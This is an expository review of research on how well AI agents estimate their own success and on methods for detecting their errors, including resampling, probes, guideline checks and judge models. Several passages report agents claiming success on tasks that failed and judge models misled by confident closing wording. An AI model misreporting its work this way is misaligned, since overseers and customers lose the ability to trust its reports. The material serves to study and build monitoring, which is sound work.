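Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed flawed and already solved entries, 87 remained. The model's stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, again worse than always saying 50%.

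The model ranked the problems better than it estimated its chances of solving them, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time could therefore use the order of the list and ignore the percentages. The gap between 54 and nine probably exaggerates the model's usual overconfidence, because the model chose the problems itself. When a model chooses the problems that look most solvable, it also selects those whose difficulty it has most underestimated.

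Some current models do much better on document work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models 41 finance questions, three times each, with tools for searching a folder of documents. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence for nearly every answer and was right about 82% of the time. When Claude Fable 5 had only the relevant documents, the answers it rated at 90% or more had an average confidence of 94.5% and were right 94.8% of the time. Adding irrelevant documents opened a gap of about five points between confidence and accuracy. The question set is small. The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers, so the true gaps may be smaller.

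### Correcting the numbers from past outcomes

If an agent gives outputs a 90% probability of being right but only 80% of them are, the shop can recalibrate by treating the agent's "90%" as 80%. This requires a record of past outputs, their stated probabilities and whether each was right, but no change to the agent itself.

Platt scaling does this with two adjustable numbers, a and b. A common version first turns each probability p into log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and then calculates

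new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

before converting the result back into a probability. The software chooses the a and b that best fit the past results. Suppose the shop's agent always says either 99% or 90%, and its refunds turn out to be right 96% and 80% of the time. With a = 0.75 and b = −0.25, the formula turns 99% into 96% and 90% into 80%.

Temperature scaling is simpler. It divides the log-odds by one number, the temperature, which is the same as setting b to zero. A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 50% but never past it. Temperature scaling can therefore correct a model that gives 95% confidence and is right 80% of the time, but not GPT-5.2-Codex, which predicted 73% success and achieved 35%.

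As long as *a* is positive, recalibration keeps the outputs in the same order, so a failed patch that scored higher than a successful one will still score higher. Li and colleagues note that any adjustment of this kind leaves AUROC unchanged.

In the SWE-bench Pro study, Platt scaling cut the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 that the bug-finding prompt achieved. The AUROC stayed at 0.58, however, so the corrected probabilities would be well calibrated but of little help in deciding which patch to open.

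The ECE of 0.01 also probably understates the error on new tasks. Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether they tested the adjustment on tasks they hadn't used to fit it. On 100 new tasks with a 35% success rate, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically have an ECE of about 0.04 or more by chance.

The shop can recalibrate only from results it knows about. If it hears of a wrong refund only when a customer complains, it will count unreported errors as successes, and the adjusted confidence figures will still be too high. It also needs enough results: if 80 of 100 refunds with the same stated confidence were right, the true rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 87%. Like test scores, the adjustment goes out of date when the system or the mix of requests changes.

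Telling the agent about its past results is a less reliable alternative. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in turn, each earning $1 for success and losing $1 for failure, with tasks chosen so that each model could solve about half. After seeing their failures, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts, and its profits rose, but it didn't get better at ranking the tasks by how likely it was to succeed. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

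Barkan and colleagues found that the models made sensible choices given the probabilities they stated. An agent whose estimate is too high can therefore reason well and still make a bad decision.

### Why agents are overconfident

One explanation is that tests reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers who train and select models for high scores will end up with models that guess. The researchers asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

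Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few separate tests of honesty would leave the incentive to guess in place. For example, if a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost three and "I don't know" scored zero, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model's chance of being right was above 75%.

This argument better explains why models answer when they are unsure than why they claim to be 98% sure. The usual benchmarks don't score stated confidence, so a model isn't penalized for overstating it. Human feedback may encourage overstatement, because raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

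A model also has little direct evidence of its own error rate. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training on text teaches a model how people express confidence, not how often they are right. People often write "I'm 95% sure" but rarely record afterwards whether they were right.

For agents, the feedback from tools can make this worse. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), a coding agent worked in business-management software and almost always reported success, whether or not it had met the goal. It got an immediate error message if it used a wrong field name, but no message if it broke a company policy or made a poor choice. The paper suggests that training on code teaches agents to treat a task as complete once the program runs. Similarly, the shop's agent gets no error message when the payment system accepts a refund for the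 wrong jacket.

Favouritism towards a model's own work seems to be a smaller factor. In a side test on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review their own and each other's patches. Both models gave GPT's patches higher estimates and were overconfident about both sets.

These explanations are compatible, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. The best evidence that training matters is that changing the training can reduce the problem.

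### Training models to state honest probabilities

Damani and colleagues proposed a direct remedy in 2025, a training method called RLCR that rewards a model for its stated probability as well as its answer. Wang and colleagues give the reward as

R = z − (c − z)²

The first term rewards a right answer and the second subtracts the Brier penalty, so the model can't gain by overstating its confidence. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, stating 80% gives an average reward of 0.50 − 0.34 = 0.16, while stating 50% gives 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25.

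In practice, this reward can bring a model's overall confidence closer to its accuracy without making it better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Wang and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and found that the model's ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

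The researchers attribute the problem to the models' behaviour before this training, when the three they examined stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers, including the wrong ones. The training can only reinforce confidence levels that the model produces, so a model that almost never states 20% has almost no chance to learn when 20% would be right. Instead, it learns to switch between a few high values that it uses often.

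Their solution is to add a stage beforehand that shows the model the whole range of confidence levels. They take many attempts at each question and set each attempt's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the attempt's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 40% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 70% and a wrong one 20%. They then balance the examples so that every confidence level appears equally often. Across 16 benchmarks, adding this stage improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reward methods they tried, while accuracy stayed similar.

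Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to state, at each step, the chance that the whole task would succeed. The training scored each estimate against the final outcome. On simulated household tasks, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate.

The gain in ranking is harder to interpret. In a separate experiment on recorded runs from three environments, training raised the AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a simple formula using only the step number and output length scored 0.79 to 0.86, partly because long runs tend to fail. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained model's confidence still scored 0.63 to 0.81, compared with about 0.5 before training, so those two factors don't explain the whole gain.

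It mostly learned which tasks were too hard for it. It was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. For the shop, that kind of confidence could help decide which requests the agent should handle at all. It would be less help in telling which of two ordinary refunds that look equally easy has gone to the wrong card.

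## Which signals reveal errors better than stated confidence?

Several signals separate right outputs from wrong ones better than an agent's stated confidence. The easiest to set up requires only permission to run the agent again. Others require a second model's probabilities, the agent's own probabilities or internal state, a round of training, or written professional guidelines. Each signal tends to miss a particular kind of mistake.

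### Asking again

An agent that is guessing will often guess differently next time. The simplest way to use this is agreement, or self-consistency, which is the share of repeated answers that match each other. Semantic entropy goes further and measures how widely the answers spread across different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers to a question and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model makes that judgment. They then calculate

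entropy = −sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × ln(share of answers in the group)

Suppose the shop asks its agent ten times when a refund will arrive. Six answers mean five days, three mean ten days and one means two weeks. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if all ten differed in meaning. Grouping by meaning matters because, without grouping, ten different wordings of "five days" would also score 2.30.

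This version counts answers, so it works with any agent. A fuller version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but it performs about the same.

The entropy describes the question as a whole, so it is 0.90 whether the agent told the customer "five days" or "two weeks". Agreement does distinguish the two, since 60% of the answers match "five days" and 10% match "two weeks".

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy from ten samples had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. The models date from 2023, and the researchers withheld the passages that contained the answers because the models made too few mistakes when given them. An agent given the returns policy should guess less often, so this method would have fewer errors to detect.

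Grouping can also go wrong. When a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice, the method treated the two dates as having different meanings and raised a false alarm.

### When the agent repeats its mistake

Resampling can't detect an error the agent makes every time. If the policy page gives an outdated figure of five days, the agent will answer "five days" all ten times and the entropy will be 0. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and say the method doesn't help with systematic errors.

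Agents' tool calls can be even more repetitive than their answers. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, had agents draft each call five times. Two agents from a widely used commercial family produced identical calls 94% to 96% of the time, and agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62. When all five drafts match, a wrong call gets the same perfect agreement score as a right one. For two open models whose calls varied more, agreement had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.81, and no method in the study clearly beat it.

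Drafting a call five times also costs five times as much as drafting it once. The shop would have to make sure its software only drafts the extra calls, since sending all five could refund the customer five times.

### Changing the question

Small changes to a question can expose errors that repeating the question misses. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

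The researchers asked 18 models every question six times. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on four tries at each of the four versions.

A single mistake can greatly lower the stricter score. Suppose a model gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right, for a single-try score of 96%. On the version it missed once, only five of the 15 ways to choose four of the six tries avoid the mistake, so the family's stricter score is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%.

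The results also show that errors often repeat. GPT-6.2 Astra, the top model, scored 97.8% on a single try. If its errors fell at random, it would have about a 70% chance of giving 16 right answers in a row. The actual figure was 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. With four tries, its chance of at least one right answer rose only to 97.9%, so asking it again would have revealed very few of its mistakes. Across all the models, about half of the lost reliability came from questions they failed on all six tries.

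Testing a model on several versions of the same problem looks more promising. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the four-version families with any failure, the model failed on only one version and solved the other three every time. A checker that asked all four versions could notice the one that didn't fit with the others.

A live check would need rewordings that keep the answer the same or change it in a known way, because some variants in the benchmark have different right answers. Failing one version is also weak evidence about whether the model fails the others, so two conflicting answers don't show which is wrong. Asking another model may not resolve this, because models often fail on the same version. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

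The size of the effect in ordinary work is unknown. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, whereas a refund agent rarely has to read images at all.

### Reading a second model's probabilities

Many commercial services hide their models' token probabilities. The shop can get round this by running a small open model alongside its agent. In *Proxy Confidence*, this second model reads the conversation, the tool's description and the proposed call, and the software then takes up to four readings from its probabilities:

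- The verdict asks whether the call is correct and calculates P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no)).
- Teacher forcing feeds in the agent's exact call and measures how likely the second model finds each value in it, such as the order number.
- Request-PMI (pointwise mutual information) measures how much more likely those values become when the model can see the customer's request.
- Tool-choice competition tests whether the model prefers the agent's chosen function to similar ones.

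Request-PMI is the log probability of a value with the request minus its log probability without the request. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on order 4471. The second model gives "4471" a probability of 0.8 with the request and 0.01 without it, so the score is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.01) = 4.4. The destination "original card" might have a probability of 0.9 either way, which would give a score of 0 because the request doesn't make that value any more likely.

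The verdict works best when the whole action is wrong, while the two likelihood measures work best when a single value is wrong. In one set of tests, where the researchers removed a detail that the call needed, the verdict had an AUROC of 0.517, close to guessing, and teacher forcing had 0.573. Averaging the two reached about 0.62 because they caught different errors. Zhao and colleagues recommend an average when the likely kind of error is unknown.

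The verdict beat stated confidence by the most on 139 solutions to hard programming problems, with an AUROC of 0.825 against 0.598. A large open model produced those verdicts, though the method takes little compute only with a small one. On five other datasets, a small model's verdict beat stated confidence by an average of only 0.022. Request-PMI did better on simple tool calls by three other agents, with gains of 0.07 to 0.28.

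Part of the advantage comes from reading a model's probabilities instead of asking it to state its confidence. When the researchers took both measures from the same 32-billion-parameter model, the probability it assigned to its verdict scored 0.09 to 0.18 higher than its stated confidence on five of six datasets.

Each reading takes about 0.12 to 0.16 seconds on one graphics processor with a 14-billion-parameter model. The second model only has to read the call, which is much faster than writing one, and it can work while the tool runs. For a refund, though, the shop should wait for the score before it sends the payment.

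Teacher forcing can score a correct call lower than a wrong one. For example, if a customer makes an unusual but valid request, the second model may assign a higher probability to the standard call than to the correct one. The shop would need some labelled examples of its own to find out whether high scores indicate correct calls or errors.

The method failed on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks where the agent's main error was leaving out actions. A score for each call can't flag a call that the agent never made. The benchmark also has no label for whether each call was correct. Scores for whole conversations were still of some use, since the more confident half of conversations succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 77% overall. The researchers make no claim about cases that depend on a fact missing from the conversation, such as whether a parcel has reached the warehouse.

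### Showing the score to the agent

An agent can also use the second model's score to correct itself. Zhao and colleagues added the score to each tool result and let the agent decide what to do next. They compared this with adding no score and with adding a random one.

| Tasks | No number | Random number | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 command-line tasks (NL2BASH) | 39.9% solved | 44.0% | 51.8% |
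| 417 tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld) | 59.5% solved | 72.7% | 73.1% |

The real score clearly beat a random number on the command-line tasks, but on the app tasks the random number helped just as much, so the improvement there did not depend on what the score measured. Without the random control, the method would have appeared to work on both sets of tasks.

This is probably because mistakes in the app tasks usually produced an error message, which already showed the agent what was wrong. On the command-line tasks, about half of the wrong steps in a set of reference runs produced normal-looking output, as a refund for the wrong jacket would.

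### Following the agent's probabilities through the run

If the shop can see its agent's token probabilities, it can use them to look for signs of failure across the whole run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes one way to do this, called Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). HTC turns the probabilities into 48 features, which describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, how the run starts and ends, and how long it is. A logistic model then converts a weighted sum of these features into a probability of success.

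An agent might choose an order with low confidence and then write a very confident reply about it. The reply alone would look safe, but features from the earlier step could reveal the low confidence. In the study's tests, the strongest single predictor most often came from the first or last step, while changes between steps appeared most often among all the features the model used.

On three of the eight benchmarks, HTC ranked runs better than the agent's stated confidence:

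| Questions | Stated confidence, AUROC | HTC, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Very hard expert questions (HLE) | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On the hardest set, expected calibration error fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but AUROC rose only slightly. HTC had mostly learned that the agent usually fails on these questions.

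The logistic model is simple enough to train on a few hundred labelled runs, and larger neural networks gave less stable results on the same amount of data. The calculation takes almost no time. HTC's main weakness is that it can miss confident mistakes, because an agent that never hesitates over the wrong order shows little sign of the error in its probabilities.

### Looking inside the model

A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers that it updates with every token. These numbers may contain information about errors that is missing from the output. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) looked for this information with two kinds of probe, small models trained to predict success from the numbers.

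The Action Representation Probe takes the model's final-layer state at the end of each action and averages these states over the run. It compresses the average to 64 numbers and feeds them to a logistic model. The second probe, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, uses 28 features that measure how far and how steadily the state moves between stages such as reasoning, acting and reading the result.

The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on command-line, database and Python tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations, the AUROCs were:

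- 0.76 for the action probe;
- 0.70 for the movement probe;
- 0.70 for HTC, on the same runs;
- 0.55 for the average token probability.

The action probe was the best method in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, with the DeepSeek model on command-line tasks, it scored 0.650 and HTC scored 0.698. The movement probe was no better than HTC on average, so the evidence for looking inside the model comes mainly from the action probe. Mammen and colleagues didn't compare either probe with stated confidence.

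Once trained, the action probe should add less than 0.05 milliseconds of delay, because it reads an internal state the model has already calculated. But the shop would have to run the model itself or persuade its provider to install the probe. It would also need a new probe after changing models, since a different model's internal numbers don't mean the same things.

The tests used completed runs, so they don't show how well a probe would work after the first or second step, when stopping the agent would save the most.

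### Training on how tasks end

A developer can train the agent's own confidence estimates against the final result instead of adding a detector. Hathidara's agent, described in the previous section, learned this way, with a Brier penalty on its estimate at every step.

A high AUROC can be misleading here because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose an agent succeeds on nine of ten attempts at an easy task and one of ten attempts at a hard one. If its stated confidence is 90% on every easy attempt and 10% on every hard one, its AUROC is 0.90. But those confidence scores don't show which easy attempt failed or which hard one succeeded.

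Hathidara therefore compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes the effect of difficulty. In a further test, he compared them only at the same step, so that the agent couldn't score well just by becoming less confident as a run went on. He also looked separately at the first three steps, where a formula based only on the step number does no better than guessing.

On simulated household tasks, training improved the agent's first estimate, made before it saw the result of any action. AUROC across all tasks rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, depending on the version of the training, but it stayed near 0.5 among attempts at the same task. In a second environment of text-based games, training helped separate attempts at the same task early on, but the gain disappeared over the full run.

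After training, 56% to 66% of the early steps in the top 10% by confidence belonged to runs that succeeded. That share was 49% before training, and the success rate for all runs was 20%. Training the agent only to write its confidence in the right format had no such effect.

The exact reward formula mattered little. In tests on recorded shopping tasks, six formulas produced AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 when the reward ignored confidence. The main drawback is the training, which requires a model the developer can change and many tasks with known outcomes.

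### Comparing the run with expert guidelines

Some professions have already written down what good work looks like. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, use medical guidelines to check an agent that orders examinations and makes a diagnosis. Their method, GLEAN, works as follows:

1. Software retrieves guidelines that match the agent's final diagnosis.
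2. For each step of the run, a second copy of the language model judges whether the step follows each guideline. The software records the probability of "yes", not a written opinion.
3. It converts the probabilities into log-odds and adds them up, giving each step half the weight of the one after it.
4. A logistic model, fitted on 100 labelled runs, turns the total into a probability that the diagnosis is right.

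For example, suppose three steps have probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9. Their log-odds are 1.39, −0.85 and 2.20, so the total is 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.5 × (−0.85) + 2.20 = 2.12. The second step counts against the diagnosis, but the strong third step outweighs it.

GLEAN had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.98 when it used three guidelines per case. The tests covered three abdominal diseases and two open models, with equal numbers of right and wrong diagnoses. Agreement among 16 samples had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91, and semantic entropy 0.72 to 0.86. Both of these signals did worse on two of the diseases, where the agent more often repeated the same wrong diagnosis.

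Most of the improvement came from adding guidelines and accumulating evidence across the steps. In a test with the smaller model, asking only whether the diagnosis was correct gave an AUROC of 0.65. Including the steps raised it to 0.69, adding a guideline raised it to 0.79, and accumulating evidence across the steps raised it to 0.85. The final calibration barely changed the ranking but cut expected calibration error from 0.22 to 0.04. The guideline's content also mattered, with a short abstract giving an AUROC of 0.76 and the full text 0.86.

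When guidelines are chosen to match the agent's diagnosis, even a wrong diagnosis can fit its guideline quite well, because symptoms such as fever and abdominal pain occur in several diseases. When GLEAN's score is uncertain, it retrieves another guideline for the original diagnosis and guidelines for two competing diagnoses, then lowers the score if the evidence also fits the competing ones. Together, these steps raised the AUROC to between 0.91 and 0.99.

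The method requires a separate judgment of each step against each guideline, so a ten-step run with three guidelines needs 30 judgments. It also depends on the guidelines being current and complete, much as a grounding check depends on its documents. A correct decision in an unusual case could score badly because it departs from standard practice.

The shop could try the same approach with its refund procedure. If the procedure requires the agent to list every matching order before it pays, a run that skips this step should score lower, even if each call looks reasonable by itself. That might catch some of the omissions that the second model's scores missed on tau2-bench, but nobody appears to have tested GLEAN on customer service.

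### Which signals carry over to new tasks

A signal that works on one kind of task can fail on another, especially if it was trained on examples. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained on a model's internal state got worse when the questions came from a dataset it wasn't trained on. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, so it avoids that problem.

HTC gives the most detailed evidence on transfer. After training on short factual questions, it scored an AUROC of 0.73 on another set of factual questions, the same as a version trained on that set. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 0.63, compared with 0.71 for a version trained on those questions.

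A change of task can worsen calibration without worsening the ranking of answers. A version trained on multiple-choice questions ranked answers to the very hard expert questions as well as one trained on those questions, with an AUROC of about 0.64 for both. But its expected calibration error was 0.50, compared with 0.03 for the other version, so its probabilities were unusable without a new adjustment. Training on seven datasets produced the lowest calibration error on a new set of tasks for general assistants, at 0.12, but direct training still ranked answers better.

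| Signal | What it needs | Typical miss | Evidence on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Several runs of the agent | An error that repeats every time | Good across question types; weak when tool calls hardly vary |
| Second model's probabilities | An open model and the proposed call | An action the agent left out | Works across several agents and tasks, but some scores can change direction |
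| HTC | The agent's token probabilities and labelled runs | A mistake made without hesitation | Good between similar tasks, poor between different ones |
| Internal probes | The model's internal state and labelled runs | Unknown; no breakdown by type of error | None; each probe was trained and tested on the same kind of task |
| Outcome training | A model that can be trained and tasks with known results | A failed attempt at a task it usually completes | Worked in a second environment after separate training there |
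| GLEAN | Written guidelines, a judge model and about 100 labelled runs | An error that the guidelines don't cover | Three diseases only |

The AUROCs in these studies don't show which signal is best overall, because the tasks, agents and error rates differ. The gap between GLEAN's 0.98 on a diagnosis and the action probe's 0.71 on Python tasks could easily reflect differences in task difficulty. No study has tested all six approaches on the same runs.

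The shop would have to use its own refunds to compare the signals available to it. If 2% of refunds are wrong, a random sample of 500 will contain only about ten errors, too few to show which of two good methods is better. Adding every wrong refund customers have reported would give it more errors to test on.

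## Can another model do the checking?

A judge model can check an agent's work well when it compares specific claims with a record of what the agent did. Judges do much worse when they read a whole run and decide whether the agent succeeded. In the largest study of this problem, they were barely better than guessing. Adding a second judge helps less than it seems to, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

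### What a judge receives and returns

A developer sets up a judge by writing a prompt, attaching the material to check and specifying the form of the answer. In Advani's tests, the standard prompt included a whole customer-service conversation, with the agent's tool calls and their results. The judge answered yes or no to whether the agent had completed the customer's task, and gave its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

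The main attraction of using a model as a judge is that nobody has to write a separate test for each task. A scripted test can easily confirm that a $240 refund exists, but not that the agent understood a rambling complaint. Wang, Gu and colleagues give this as the reason tests of phone-operating agents increasingly rely on model judges (*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, 2026).

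### How common false success is

Advani looked for false success, where an agent reports success but the system's final state shows that the task failed. The main set has 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench's simulated customer-service tasks. Software compared each final database with the correct one and found 1,730 failures.

Advani then sorted the failures by searching each closing message for two lists of phrases: completion phrases, such as "successfully" and "has been", and admissions, such as "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human". A failure with only completion phrases counted as a false success (616 runs), and one with only admissions counted as an honest failure (753). The other 361 had both or neither. A human check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

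| Setting | Runs | Failures | False successes among failures | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Advani suggests that this discourages false claims, but with only one such setting, other explanations remain possible. The share of failures involving false claims also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason in writing that the action must have worked instead of checking.

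A second set covers AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. These agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so the labels don't depend on how a message sounds. In 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such a status, the agent wrote "success". This figure excludes two agent designs that never write "fail". It also excludes every run that succeeded, so it is far higher than the share of all tasks that end in a false success.

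### How the judges did

Five judge models classified tau2-bench runs as false or real successes, with about 100 runs of each kind. The averages below come from the published scores.

| What the judge saw or was told | Claude Sonnet 4.5, AUROC | Average of the judges tested, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| The run without the closing message | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| The whole run and a five-point checklist | 0.58 | 0.53 |
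| Requests, tool calls and results only | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| The whole run, with an instruction to go turn by turn | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| The whole run and the official task specification (three judges) | 0.63 | 0.56 |

No judge exceeded 0.65 with any prompt. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.08, so the differences between prompts mean little. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did no better than the others.

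Advani's explanation is that confident closing language misleads the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs that ended with completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs that ended with admissions of failure, whatever the outcome. Part of that gap is reasonable, since an agent that admits failure has probably failed. To better isolate the effect of the wording, another test had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures to sound successful, leaving the tool calls unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs that had contained a clear admission.

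Confident wording therefore misleads judges, but it can't be the main reason for their low scores. When Advani removed the closing message, the judges' average AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.56.

Another likely reason is that the conversation doesn't always show that the task failed. If an agent refunds the wrong jacket, for example, the log still matches its claim. Missing information can't explain everything, though, because judges given the task specification, including its list of expected actions, still scored no higher than 0.63.

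The AppWorld result for judges is less informative than it looks. Three judges saw only the names of the agent's calls, without their results, and had to say whether the agent had completed its task. Their best AUROC for separating false successes from honest failures was 0.54. But all 200 runs had failed, so the correct answer was always "no". The AUROC therefore measures only whether a judge was more confident of failure in one group than in the other, which the judges weren't asked to assess.

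### Simple classifiers and their limits

Advani also trained classifiers that count single words and two-word phrases, giving less weight to those that appear in most runs. On tasks that weren't in the training data, two versions had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.83. The classifiers take about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

Advani reports that a classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. The published figures don't support so large a gap. When each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier's recall of 72% and precision of 50% imply that about 7% of its runs were false successes. The judge's recall of 13% and precision of 58% imply about 45%. At that rate, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs would find only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors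 are, so the classifier's 0.83 against the judge's 0.64 is the fairer comparison.

There is also a risk of circularity. The classifier's strongest clues include "has been", "successfully" and "refund of", which are the phrases that define a false success. Real successes didn't have to contain them, so the classifier could score well partly by rediscovering the labelling rule. Advani ran three controls:

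- Removing the 30 strongest clues lowered the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939.
- Training on everything except the closing message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone.
- On AppWorld, where neither the labels nor the clues come from the agent's prose, the AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.95.

These controls leave some doubt. In the test without the strongest clues, and apparently in the one without the closing message, the same task could appear in both training and test data. The classifier may therefore have learned which tasks usually fail, and its score did drop from 0.940 to 0.825 on unseen tasks. The AppWorld classifier separates two kinds of failure, so it doesn't show that a classifier can tell failure from success. A stronger control would compare false successes only with real successes that use the same closing phrases.

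The classifiers also transfer poorly to new settings. Those trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, had an average AUROC of 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the simplest classifier's AUROC to 0.83. If 1% of its refund replies were false successes, the shop would have to review about 10,000 replies to find 100 of them.

### Why a newer judge did much better

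FaithDetector, the GPT-6 Astra system that compares coding agents' reports with their records, did far better than any of Advani's judges. The results can be put on one scale by treating a yes-or-no verdict as a two-valued score, whose AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. On that scale, FaithDetector scores 0.92, GPT-6 Astra with a one-line prompt scores 0.78, and Advani's best judge scores 0.64.

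The increase from 0.78 to 0.92 comes from FaithDetector's procedure, since the model, reports and records were the same. Yang and colleagues didn't test how much of the increase came from the taxonomy of errors in the prompt and how much came from checking every claim in turn.

The step from 0.64 to 0.78 is harder to explain because several things changed at once, including the model. Recent judges can agree closely with people. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 matched human decisions 96% of the time when given a written list of criteria. But nobody appears to have run GPT-6 Astra on Advani's conversations, and a newer model isn't always a better judge. In *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 54%, while the older GPT-5 had 61%. More reasoning didn't reliably help either, since GPT-5 mini scored 76% with medium effort and 74% with high.

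The two studies also asked their judges different questions. Advani's judges decided whether a whole task had succeeded, while Yang and colleagues' looked for claims that the record didn't support. Unsupported claims are easier to judge from a log, and a report can be accurate even if the task failed. Neither study asked the same judge both questions. In Advani's study, changing only the instructions, by adding a checklist or telling the judge to go turn by turn, made almost no difference.

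The evidence available to the judge is the only factor that a study has isolated. Shi and colleagues gave two models finished runs to judge, first as text and then with tools for inspecting the result, such as web searches and database queries. With the tools, F1 rose from 59% to 72% for GPT-5 mini and from 64% to 77% for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on presentation slides but only 2 on one type of database task. These scores are still modest, because a judge that always answered "success" would get an F1 of 67% if half the runs had succeeded.

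Results from phone-operating agents also suggest that evidence helps a model check an agent's work. Wang and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5, Advani's best judge, screenshots or descriptions of the phone's screen from 931 runs, and it judged 78% to 87% of the runs correctly. Those runs included obvious failures as well as hidden ones, so they may simply have been easier to judge.

Better evidence therefore helps by itself, and so does some part of FaithDetector's procedure. It is unknown how much the newer model and the narrower question contributed.

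### Why two judges can miss the same errors

Suppose the agent writes 100 wrong refund replies and each of two judges misses 20. If their misses are independent, the second judge will miss 20% of the 20 replies that got past the first, so only 4 will get past both. If both judges find the same replies hard, all 20 will. In general,

share missed by both = 0.2 × 0.2 + r × 0.2 × 0.8

where r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for identical ones.

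| Correlation between misses | Wrong replies that get past both judges |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 100 |
| 0.39 | 10 of 100 |
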